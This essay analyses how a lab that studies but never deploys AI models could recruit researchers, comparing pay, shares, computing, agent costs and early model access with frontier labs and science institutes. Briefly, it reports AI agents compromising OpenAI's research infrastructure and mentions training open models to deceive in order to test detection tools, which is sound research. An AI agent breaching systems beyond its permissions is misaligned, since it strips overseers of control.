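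Many frontier-lab researchers speak quite freely. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best ones are so scarce that companies let them criticize rivals and discuss the AI race on the social network X. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns. A nonprofit therefore can't assume that candidates expect to have to keep quiet at a frontier lab. But a company that tolerates an employee's opinions about safety can still refuse to let her publish a valuable training method.

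### Who has left, and where they went

It is hard to find a well-known researcher who left a frontier lab mainly because of limits on publishing. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one, according to Zeki Data, a company that tracks researchers' careers through public information. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

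But 60 percent of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which have commercial secrets of their own. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff described large cash offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies that hadn't yet listed. It also reports exhaustion, with one engineer describing 60-hour weeks. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Publication limits may have contributed to some of these departures, but the evidence for the other causes is stronger.

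Famous researchers who want more control can also start companies. David Silver, who led major DeepMind projects on game-playing AI, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion and is valued at $5.1 billion. Founders can choose their research and own a large part of the company. A study-only lab would have to compete with that option as well as with frontier labs.

There is little sign that researchers are returning to universities in large numbers, although the Federation of American Scientists says many in industry are looking for jobs there. If 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind went to three competitors, at most 40 percent went to universities, start-ups and all other employers combined. In the Census records up to 2021, about 30 percent of academics who had moved to industry were no longer in industry five years later, so some return is normal. The Federation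 may still be right, because universities have few senior vacancies and many researchers could be looking without finding a job.

People who choose industry may also care less about academic freedom in the first place. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry were less interested in the academic side of science than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and resources. Universities may therefore find it easier to keep people who like academic life than to win back those who left.

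*Matching or Clashing* (Dreier, Goethner and Lawson, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers surveyed 469 scientists in Germany and checked where they worked about three and a half years later. Scientists who had wanted to leave were the most likely to have moved to industry, especially if they had a job offer. Those who had an offer but didn't want to leave were the least likely to go, even less likely than those without an offer. A university may not need to match every outside offer if its scientists are happy. But the German offers were presumably much smaller than a frontier lab's, so it's unclear how many happy scientists would refuse $1 million a year.

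### The case for refusing a lab job

Frazier and Chandar link their choice to stay at universities to the loss of expertise outside the labs. They argue that knowledge of AI brings power and is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower".

In Stern's explanation, biologists accepted lower pay because they themselves wanted to publish and choose their projects, whereas Frazier and Chandar are concerned about a benefit that goes mostly to other people. A university can use their argument to recruit someone who shares that concern, much as a nonprofit uses its mission, but it won't persuade a researcher who just wants the most interesting job.

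That researcher may find better problems at a frontier lab. Frazier and Chandar acknowledge that lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public has. They add that the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor. A safety researcher at a lab can look for a flaw in a new model and test a fix before release, whereas an academic may not see the model until months later.

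Lab researchers may also have more influence over policy than academics do. OpenAI employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company says its policies depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. At Google, Turner spent months arguing against the Pentagon contract without success.

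An academic can't cancel such a contract either, but she can criticize it without risking her job or her shares. Independence is most useful to someone who advises regulators or checks companies' claims. A researcher who studies AI's effects on law or employment can do much of her work outside the labs, but one who studies how the newest models work has more to lose by staying away.

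## Does access to large models and computing power make up for lower pay?

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab may lose tools as well as money. She needs computing power to run experiments. To study how a model works, she also needs its parameters, the numbers set during training. She may want to use models before their release and to hand part of her work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

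The table shows roughly who has each kind of access. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

| Access | Frontier labs | Government institutes | Universities | Nonprofit labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | The most, shared among many projects | AISI promises "ample compute" | Little of their own, plus shared public machines | Whatever donors and grants pay for |
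| Internal workings of large models | Their own models | Open-weight models, others by agreement | Open-weight models | Open-weight models; Ai2 also trains its own |
| Unreleased models | Their own | By agreement with companies | Usually none | By agreement with companies |
| AI agents | Released and unreleased, at running cost | Mostly released ones, at market prices | Released ones, at market prices | Released ones, at market prices |

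### Computing power and the professors who don't return

Anthropic's $5 billion of spending on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $54 million a day. Ai2's project to build open models for science has $152 million for five years, which Anthropic would spend in less than three days at that rate. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, but even if only a tenth of it went to research, the company would spend the equivalent of the project's whole budget on research computing in four weeks.

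Universities can sometimes train a large model on a public supercomputer, as two Swiss universities did with Apertus. Most professors can't count on that, because a national supercomputer has to serve many other projects. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, a group with only a few million dollars a year of its own can evaluate existing models but can't train a model at industry scale.

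Professors have been leaving for technology companies for about 15 years. According to The Information, as relayed by 张, the main reason throughout has been that the best AI research needs expensive computing power that most universities can't supply. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, describes a cycle that should make up for the departures, in which professors go to a company, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and come back to teach them to students. He expects the cycle to fail because most of his colleagues on leave won't want to give up a company's resources.

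Gonzalez knows these people, but he was describing how he would feel in their place. Professors on leave also have unvested shares that they would lose by returning, and they may find it easier to tell a former colleague that they are staying for the computers than for the money. Rahul Jain, who took a sabbatical to join Google DeepMind, had been working on training methods for small open models, a subject better suited to a university's equipment than most. He may have wanted to try his methods on larger models, or he may have gone for the pay or some other reason.

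A university could test whether computing power makes up for lower pay by offering it to returning professors without a raise. For example, a donor could offer ten professors on leave $2 million a year each for computing if they came back on their old salaries. If seven returned, a lack of computing power had probably been the main obstacle. If none did, either salary or shares mattered more, or $2 million was too little. The trial would cost up to $20 million a year, about as much as employing 20 ordinary frontier-lab researchers.

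Researchers inside a frontier lab don't get all the computing power they want either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how its researchers use AI, lists computing power as one of the limits on progress. Researchers can also lose access suddenly. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

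In August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons. In the experiments it tracked, the computing used for models of that class fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but its researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. Staff at a frontier lab who lose access to one model can usually still use the lab's chips and other models, while a professor whose computing grant ends may have no chips or models to use.

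### What it would cost to match OpenAI's use of agents

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That comes to $600,000 a year, assuming 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day, which comes to $5.75 million a year.

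Most other employers could not afford to match the median. A nonprofit with 30 researchers would need $18 million a year for agents alone. CAISI's entire $15 million would cover agents for 25 people and leave nothing for salaries. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of postdoc pay, a university that gave a postdoc the same allowance would spend 12 times as much on her agents as on her pay.

These sums overstate what OpenAI pays, because it can run its own models at cost. If running them costs half the list price, the company spends $300,000 on use that would cost an outsider $600,000. But it gives up the revenue from selling that computing time to customers, at least when chips are scarce. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the median for scientists alone could be higher or lower.

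The cost is also rising too fast for an annual budget. The median was a little over $600 a day in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds the same rate of growth for OpenAI's researchers as a group. A nonprofit that budgeted in August to match OpenAI's median would have covered only a quarter of it by October. The growth can't last long, since another year of monthly doubling would bring the median to nearly $10 million a day.

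An outside group may not need to match this spending to get most of the benefit. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent of them, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Agents succeed 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs, but they fail at three-quarters of the harder coding tasks that Udinmwen mentions, which involve the software that runs finished models. A researcher with $60,000 a year for agents, a tenth of the OpenAI median, could use them only where they are reliable and would probably keep much more than a tenth of the benefit.

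OpenAI's staff seem to value agents highly. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The figure may be too high, because the choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells agents.

Replacing some staff with AI agents could save money at a frontier lab but lose money at an employer that pays less. Suppose each member of a ten-person team at a frontier lab costs $1 million a year. Going without four of them for three months saves $1 million, and agents for the remaining six cost $900,000 at list prices. A nonprofit that pays $300,000 each would save only $300,000 by giving up four people for the same period, and the agents would still cost $900,000, so its spending would rise by $600,000.

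A nonprofit with some money to spare might still do better to spend it on agents than on pay. If it raised a Californian researcher's salary from $400,000 to $1 million, she would keep only about half of the extra $600,000 after tax. If it spent the $600,000 on agents for her work instead, she would owe no tax on it, so she would prefer this to the raise if she valued the agents at more than about $300,000. The nonprofit would also get more research done. This still wouldn't match a frontier lab's offer, which would include both the $1 million salary and the agents.

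Going without agents may become a larger sacrifice as they improve. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment. If METR is right, someone who does similar research without agents will fall behind her former colleagues, though less so on work that depends on judgment. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgment and said people had come up with the ideas they sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they credited agents with helping with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

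### Early access and the dispute of September 2026

One of the main things the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers recruits is pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a company's model before its release. On its careers page, AISI also promises freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Universities can offer that freedom too, but hardly any can give researchers access to unreleased models.

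AISI can't guarantee that access because it doesn't own the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. In 2026 it turned out to also need the American government's goodwill.

The American government had been taking more control over early access for months. In May, the government signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In July, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organizations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programs, Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed, according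 to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

Anthropic then withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI in September. It said only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as AISI's second setback of the month.

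An American official gave Politico two reasons: the companies are American, and the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would comment.

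On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American companies could again give AISI early access. This report came 17 days after the newspaper report of the restriction, although AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, presents the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work.

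Seventeen days matters because companies release models quickly, and a tester who gets a model after its release can still study it but can no longer help fix it before the public uses it. She also can't buy access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which only certain American organizations could use. Suppose an AISI researcher accepts £40,000 a year less than she could earn elsewhere because she will see ten important models early. If a dispute prevents her from seeing three of them, she gets about £28,000 worth of the access she was promised. AISI can't make up the difference, because its salary scale doesn't include compensation for lost access.

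Other employers face the same risk. Earlier in 2026 the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. A rule like that also affects foreign researchers at American universities and nonprofits. CAISI faces less of this risk because it is part of the government that was asking to test models first. An American researcher who cares most about early access might therefore prefer CAISI to AISI, if CAISI is hiring.

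Companies can also limit what outsiders publish about what they have seen. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not see all the reasons for METR's conclusion. A researcher who left a frontier lab partly to publish freely would find some of the same secrecy in a nonprofit that depends on the lab for access.

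It's hard to tell how much early access has helped AISI recruit, because AISI also offers a mission, influence on policy and good colleagues. If applications fell while the dispute put access in doubt and recovered afterwards, that might suggest access matters to applicants, but AISI hasn't published those figures.

### Studying open-weight models instead

Researchers can study open-weight models without asking for permission, and these models have become quite close to the best closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

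Open-weight models lag further behind the models frontier-lab staff use, because staff get new models before the public does. If staff get a model three months before its release, someone using the best open-weight model is seven to ten months behind them. The lag may also differ for skills other than cybersecurity.

For some research, a few months hardly matter. A researcher who has a model's parameters on her own machines can record what happens inside it at each step, change part of it and see how its answers change. She can also train it further, for example to behave deceptively in some situations so that she can test whether her tools detect the deception. Other scientists can repeat the experiment on the same model, which may be impossible with a closed model that the company updates or withdraws. Much of interpretability and a good deal of alignment research can be done this way.

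She also needs nobody's permission. The security review that the US government planned in August applied only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Governments could change that, and companies could stop publishing the parameters of their best models, but neither could easily take back a model she has already downloaded.

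Open-weight models don't help a researcher find out whether a particular company's next model is dangerous. A flaw in Claude may not exist in DeepSeek's model, and a safeguard that works on one may fail on the other. The developer of an open-weight model may also keep its training data private, which makes it hard to find out why the model behaves as it does. Fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus avoid this problem, though Apertus is less capable.

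Open-weight models can be free to download, but doing research with them still costs money. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory. A group would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold it, and several times as many to train all its parameters further. A university group with four such chips has to use a smaller model or rent computing time elsewhere.

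How well open-weight models replace a frontier lab's own models depends on the job. An interpretability researcher might give up $50,000 a year in pay to work on the newest closed model instead of an open one that is six months behind. Someone who tests new models for dangerous abilities might give up $300,000, because she can't do that work on an older model. A nonprofit without special access to closed models should find the interpretability researcher much easier to recruit, provided it can pay for the chips.

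### What a study-only lab would add

A study-only lab that ran just open-weight models would give researchers little that a well-equipped university couldn't. It could offer much more if it trained its own large models, because its staff would have the parameters, the training data and copies of the model saved at every stage of training. They could watch an ability appear and look for the data that produced it. No company could withdraw the model, although a government could still restrict who worked on it. If the model were good enough, the lab could also run it as an agent at cost instead of paying list prices.

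The study-only lab would also have no customers competing for its chips. Suppose it had 50 researchers and $500 million a year for computing, or $10 million per researcher. A frontier lab with 1,000 researchers and $5 billion a year for research computing would have $5 million per researcher. The study-only lab could promise each researcher more computing power, but the frontier lab could spend $1 billion on a single model, twice the study-only lab's entire computing budget. A researcher who wants to run many experiments might prefer the study-only lab, but one who wants to work on the largest model would not.

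This kind of access would help the study-only lab most against other employers that pay less than frontier labs. Suppose a researcher values full access to a large model and its training history at $300,000 a year. A university offers her $150,000 and a nonprofit offers $500,000, both without this access. The study-only lab offers $400,000 with it, which is worth $700,000 to her, so she prefers that offer to the other two.

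Suppose a researcher values access to large models and computing power at $300,000. A study-only lab that pays her $400,000 and trains its own models can offer that access, which makes its offer worth $700,000 to her. A frontier lab that pays $1 million can offer the same access, so its offer is worth $1.3 million. The study-only lab is still behind by the full $600,000 difference in pay, though it would be $900,000 behind if it didn't train its own models. The frontier lab also pays part of the $1 million in equity, which could become worth much more.

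To narrow the gap, the study-only lab would have to offer experiments that a frontier lab won't run. For example, it could train the same large model twice, omitting one kind of text the second time, to learn which behavior that text causes. A company has less reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on a second model that no customer would prefer to the first. If the researcher valued such experiments at another $200,000 a year, the study-only lab would still be $400,000 behind.

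## What could a lab that never deploys offer, and whom could it hire?

A study-only lab with a large computing budget could close much of the pay gap with cash, because salaries would be small compared with the cost of the chips. The table compares a lab that spends $1 billion a year on computing and employs 100 researchers with one that has $30 million a year for everything and employs 30. It leaves out benefits, support staff and buildings, and counts the large lab's budget as computing plus payroll.

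| Pay per researcher | Large lab's payroll | Share of its budget | Small lab's payroll | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $25 million | 2.4% | $7.5 million | 25% |
| $500,000 | $50 million | 4.8% | $15 million | 50% |
| $1 million | $100 million | 9.1% | $30 million | 100% |

Paying everyone at the large lab $1 million instead of $500,000 would cost the same as 18 days of computing. The raise would be easy to justify, because a discovery that cut computing costs by 2 percent would save $20 million, enough to pay 20 people at the higher rate. If the small lab spent half its budget on computing, the same discovery would save it only $300,000, so it has little reason to bid for top researchers.

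Money limits the small lab. If benefits and support staff add a third to payroll, 30 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $20 million, which would leave about $330,000 per researcher for computing on a $30 million budget. Ten researchers at $1 million each would cost $13.3 million and leave about $1.7 million per researcher. The team of ten may be the better choice for work on large models, although the lab would lose a tenth of its researchers if one left.

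The large lab would run into other limits first. If it were a US government agency, the federal pay ceiling would rule out even a $250,000 salary, unless a contractor ran the lab, as in the research center that the Federation of American Scientists proposes. A nonprofit could pay $1 million if its board showed that similar employers pay that much, but it would owe the 21 percent tax on anything above $1 million. Raising one star's pay from $1 million to $3 million would cost $2.42 million including the tax, which a lab with $1 billion could easily afford. Doing the same for all 100 researchers would cost $242 million, so fairness among staff would limit a star's pay more than the budget would.

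The Janelia Research Campus, a biology center in Virginia, pays all the heads of its research groups on a non-negotiable salary scale, according to its 2025 advertisement *Group Leader*. They don't have to wonder whether a colleague negotiated a better deal, but Janelia can't hire anyone who insists on more than the scale allows.

Donor funding limits both labs. The small one is about the size a single funder might support. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Stan adds that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public, so a nonprofit's salaries can depend on the stock market even if it grants no shares. The large lab would need a government or several very rich donors. Its computing alone would cost more than twice the $450 million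 that the Simons Foundation budgets each year for grants and programs.

### Three research organizations that pay without shares

D. E. Shaw Research in New York simulates how proteins and other molecules move. The Flatiron Institute, also in New York, develops computing methods for science, including machine learning. Janelia studies the brain and builds tools for biologists. None of them includes shares in the pay it advertises.

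The table uses D. E. Shaw Research's *Current Opportunities*, Flatiron Institute's *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025) and a postdoc advertisement from Janelia Research Campus.

| Organization | Main funder | Advertised pay | Length of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. E. Shaw Research | Its founder, with some income from drug licenses | $300,000–$600,000 plus bonuses for machine-learning researchers | Two years for some junior posts, no stated limit for others |
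| Flatiron Institute | Simons Foundation | $155,000–$215,000 for research scientists, $250,000–$315,000 for senior ones | Two or three years for research fellows |
| Janelia | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | $74,200 for a new postdoc | Up to ten years for group leaders |

Only D. E. Shaw Research pays salaries like a frontier lab's. The top of its range is $100,000 above the top of OpenAI's range for an alignment researcher, before bonuses. In July 2026 it also offered $250,000 to $400,000 to scientists who prepare data for its machine-learning team (D. E. Shaw Research, *Scientist, Drug Discovery Data for AI/ML*, 2026).

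David Shaw's lab began much as a study-only lab might, with drugs a distant hope. Shaw, a computer scientist who had founded a successful hedge fund, wanted to return to research, and by about 2009 he had a team of 75. He had also spent tens of millions of dollars on a special-purpose supercomputer named Anton, according to Institutional Investor's *David Shaw's War On Cancer*. In Hanrahan's *A Conversation with David E. Shaw*, Shaw describes the work as basic research with a long horizon and says he likes to think of Anton as a computational microscope.

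They have since become a business. In 2022 the lab licensed a group of possible drugs for immune diseases to Eli Lilly (D. E. Shaw Research, 2022), and PharmaCompass puts the upfront payment at $60 million. That would pay 100 researchers $500,000 a year each for about 14 months. D. E. Shaw Research's *Drug Discovery* reports that the lab's work has helped bring eight drugs into clinical trials, four of them with Relay Therapeutics, a company the lab co-founded.

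A lab can therefore keep its instrument and sell its findings. A study-only lab with a model of proteins could try the same, but it is hard to see who would pay $60 million for an explanation of how a language model stores facts. The change took about two decades, and few AI funders would wait that long for income.

The Flatiron Institute pays much less than OpenAI, and even its senior scientists' highest salaries are near the bottom of OpenAI's range. It makes up for this with secure funding. Its scientists don't have to apply for grants, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute* (2020), and a team of software engineers and data scientists helps them use supercomputers. The foundation planned the institute as a permanent home for up to 250 scientists, according to its *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data* (2016).

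This was enough to attract Léon Bottou, who had spent eleven years at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. In *Joining the Flatiron Institute*, he explains that he had come to think understanding AI was more important than just building it. He is an excellent recruit for a study-only lab, but he is one person, and his account doesn't mention pay.

Janelia offers full funding but no permanent jobs, and many recruits gave up tenure to come. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (Rubin and O'Shea, 2019) describes a plan that gives new group leaders five years, then another five if they pass a review. At the end, they can compete for a "transfer ticket", which lets them take the institute's funding to a university. Those who fail the final review get about $1.5 million over two years to continue their research elsewhere.

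Turnover rates for the three organizations don't seem to be public, but Janelia's rules imply a minimum. Rubin and O'Shea expected about 60 group leaders, two-thirds on terms of up to ten years and the rest on terms of up to 14. Even if everyone served the full term, five or six would leave each year. Flatiron's research fellows get two years, with a possible third, and one machine-learning fellow who finished in 2025 now works at Nvidia. This is only one case, but a study-only lab should expect similar departures.

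Janelia's approach would be harder to use in AI because Janelia competes for researchers mainly with universities, and few biologists give up $1 million a year to work there. Paying 30 AI researchers $500,000 each costs $15 million, which would pay about 200 of Janelia's new postdocs. Janelia's research areas are also cheap by AI standards. It offered about $250 million over 15 years for a new one, or about $17 million a year, which the large study-only lab would spend on computing in six days.

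Janelia's scientists also build their reputations by sharing the tools they make. More than 900 laboratories have received its fluorescent dyes. A study-only lab could publish its analysis tools but couldn't release the model, so its researchers would have less to show a future employer.

### Substitutes for shares

Deferred cash is the simplest substitute for shares. The researcher in the earlier example considered a frontier lab's offer of $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares to be worth as much as a guaranteed $812,000. A study-only lab could match that by paying her a $400,000 salary and setting aside another $412,000 each year, which would become hers four years later if she stayed. It would have to add interest for the wait, which it could earn by investing the money. For 100 researchers, salaries and deferred pay would come to $81 million a year before interest, or about 8 percent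 of what the large lab spends on computing.

If the lab is a nonprofit, the timing of vesting affects how much tax it owes. If one year's award vests each year, she eventually receives $812,000 a year plus interest, which should stay below the $1 million at which the 21 percent tax begins. If four awards vested together, she would receive about $2.05 million that year, and the lab would owe roughly $220,000.

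Deferred cash can't match what an optimist expects from equity. If she thought the shares more likely to triple, she might value the frontier lab's offer at $960,000, and the lab that never deploys would have to defer $560,000 a year. But some people value shares at less than investors do. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued. Someone with his doubts should welcome cash, even if it is deferred.

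Deferred pay makes the staff less independent. After four years, a researcher would have over $1.6 million at stake and might hesitate to criticize the director or report that the lab had broken its own rules. To reduce this risk, an outside trustee could decide whether a dismissed employee keeps her deferred pay. Deferred pay also helps with secrecy, because it gives people who know the lab's methods a reason to stay.

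A lab can add some upside by tying the deferred money to a stock index. It puts the $412,000 into an index fund and promises her whatever that investment is worth in four years. She gets $577,000 if the index rises 40 percent and $288,000 if it falls 30 percent. The lab's cost is the same either way because the investment covers the payment. If the lab made the same promise to 100 researchers without buying the fund, a 40 percent rise would cost it an extra $16.5 million.

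No broad index is likely to grow thirtyfold, as early Anthropic shares did. An index of AI companies would come closer, but staff would then gain when the companies they study did well. OpenAI's early offer of shares in Y Combinator start-ups was similar. A fund that excludes AI companies and their chip suppliers would best protect staff's independence but appeal least to candidates.

Retention bonuses suit the small lab because it can limit them to a few people and a short period. Paying five researchers $300,000 each to stay until a large experiment ends would cost $1.5 million, or 5 percent of the lab's budget. Paying all 30 would cost $9 million. Bonuses do little harm to independence and help keep secrets inside the lab while they are still new. However, several people could leave in the month after they receive the money.

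Fixed-term posts cost nothing extra, and they appeal to people who don't want to commit to a lower salary for long. D. E. Shaw Research asks its junior associates to stay at least two years, pays them $200,000 to $240,000, and tells applicants that earlier associates went on to top PhD programs. Fixed terms make it harder to keep methods secret, however. If the large lab gave everyone a five-year term, 20 researchers would leave each year, and within five years as many people would know its methods outside the lab as inside. Researchers near the end of a term may also be too lenient toward a company they hope to join.

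The lab could reduce both problems by copying Janelia's transitional funding and paying it only to people who go to universities or nonprofits. At $1.5 million each, 20 leavers a year would cost the large lab $30 million, or 3 percent of its spending on computing. Six leavers a year would cost the small lab $9 million, so it could afford this only for one or two of its leaders. For people going to universities, a computing allowance might work as well as money.

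Secondments look like the cheapest option. A researcher spends two years at the study-only lab while a frontier lab keeps her on its staff and her shares continue to vest, so she gives up little. The study-only lab gets a researcher who earns $1 million but pays only an agreed part of her salary. Her conflict of interest is smaller than if she tested her own company's products for the government, as long as she studies only the host lab's models. But her company can call her back, and she will still know what she has learned even if she signs a confidentiality agreement.

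Some researchers might accept a lower salary for the right to found a company later, as people at the Allen Institute for AI have done. Offering this right costs the lab almost nothing at first, but a researcher who plans to start a company has a reason to save her best idea for it and to steer her work toward things that sell. The right would also have to exclude companies that sell models built with the lab's methods, or the lab would still be contributing to deployment through its former staff.

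### Which researchers are within reach?

A study-only lab's most obvious recruits are early-career researchers, because it can offer them responsibility that a frontier lab reserves for senior people. About a fifth of Janelia's group leaders came straight from graduate training. Rubin and O'Shea found that such people rarely put themselves forward, so Janelia had to seek them out. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Lead a lab at Janelia*, a new group leader can currently employ two scientists for the first five years and four after that. The large study-only lab could give a 28-year-old control of $10 million of computing a year, its average per researcher.

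A small lab could also look for people the companies have overlooked by chance. Whether the ICLR conference accepts a middling paper depends partly on luck, so the lab could read the published reviews of rejected papers and interview authors who narrowly missed. These people are about as good as the accepted authors but have fewer offers.

Hiring outside the main hubs also saves money. The AI Security Institute fills technical posts in London for at most £145,000, less than 40% of $500,000. Janelia, 55 kilometers from Washington, makes its location easier to accept with on-site child care and housing for more than a quarter of the people who work there. Spreading out is a security problem for a study-only lab, because each extra office is another place from which someone could steal the model, and governments may forbid foreign staff to work on it. Remote researchers could do most of their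 work on open-weight models instead.

Specialists can be cheap to hire when their skills don't improve a product. Leslie Greengard, who directed the Simons Foundation's first computing center, argues that universities give too little credit to people who spend years building scientific software. Janelia has a similar view of tool-builders, and three-quarters of its researchers with six-figure salaries don't lead a group. Frontier labs may undervalue other specialists, such as statisticians who design careful experiments or neuroscientists who trace brain circuits. One of Janelia's original subjects was how circuits of neurons store and process information, which is similar to what interpretability researchers study in models. A new postdoc there could more than triple her pay by moving to the small study-only lab for $250,000. But this advantage may not last, because frontier labs now hire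 mathematicians and economists.

Some senior people want to do research again. Janelia has attracted scientists eager to return to the bench, and Shaw started his lab after managing had made him feel stupider each year. Lilian Weng wanted a more focused job than being a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A study-only lab could have offered her that kind of job.

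### People already rich from lab shares

Researchers with large shareholdings should be the easiest to hire, because the pay gap matters least to them. Giving up $400,000 a year for three years costs $1.2 million, which is 12 percent of a $10 million fortune and about 1 percent of a $100 million one. There are now many such people. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026. By one estimate, up to 2,800 Anthropic employees held more than $10 million at the listing. Many of those employees are not researchers, but 1 percent of the group would nearly fill the small study-only lab.

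Nobody seems to have studied what these people do next, and the individual cases differ. Shaw became rich and then spent his time and money on research, but he founded the lab himself. Bottou left Meta for a nonprofit late in his career. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the dangers of the AI race, as he told Booth (2026) in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, though it isn't clear how much his shares affected his decision. By contrast, John Jumper and Noam Shazeer both went from Google to another frontier lab, though they could presumably have afforded to work almost anywhere.

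Wealth also makes it easier to stay and argue, as some of the highly paid researchers Curi describes are doing. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing early allies in the AI safety movement as it becomes a large public company. Employees who share those allies' disappointment may become easier to recruit, but discontent outside the company doesn't show that its researchers want to leave.

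A study-only lab should probably approach Anthropic's staff in 2027, once they can sell more of their shares. It would have to ask recruits to sell those shares, because a researcher who still had $10 million in Anthropic would lose money if she found a serious flaw that Claude shared. It would also need to give them work they enjoy, since deferred cash won't keep someone who doesn't need the money.

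Rich researchers could also pay for the lab. Someone with $100 million could fund the small lab for about three years and work there, much as Shaw did. Colleagues might find it hard to tell such a funder that her favorite project was failing.

### Will AI agents reduce the number of researchers a lab needs?

Agents could let a study-only lab employ fewer researchers and pay each one more. Its computing budget limits how many large experiments it can run, so it won't need more people just because each gets more done. If the large lab's researchers spend 70 percent of their time writing code and watching experiments, and agents take over all of that, 30 people could do the work of 100. Agents for those 30 would cost $18 million a year if each person used them at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher. If that money came out of the lab's $50 million payroll budget, $32 million would be left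 for pay, or nearly $1.1 million per researcher instead of $500,000.

The remaining 30 would be mostly choosing experiments and judging results. Epoch AI expects such work to become better paid, because people with good research instincts and years of management experience will be able to direct many agents at once. It suggests that even $100 million a year may not be enough for the best. This prediction is based on economic reasoning, and no pay data supports it yet.

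A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, which Epoch AI cites, helps explain why more agents may not replace such people. In the model, researchers look for ideas independently, and each extra researcher finds fewer new ones because others have already found the easy ones. If one agent would find 30 percent of the good ideas within its reach, two would find 51 percent and ten would find 97 percent. An eleventh would add less than 1 percentage point. A person who looked for a different kind of idea could add far more. However, a lab could also tell its agents to try different approaches, which would keep extra agents useful for longer.

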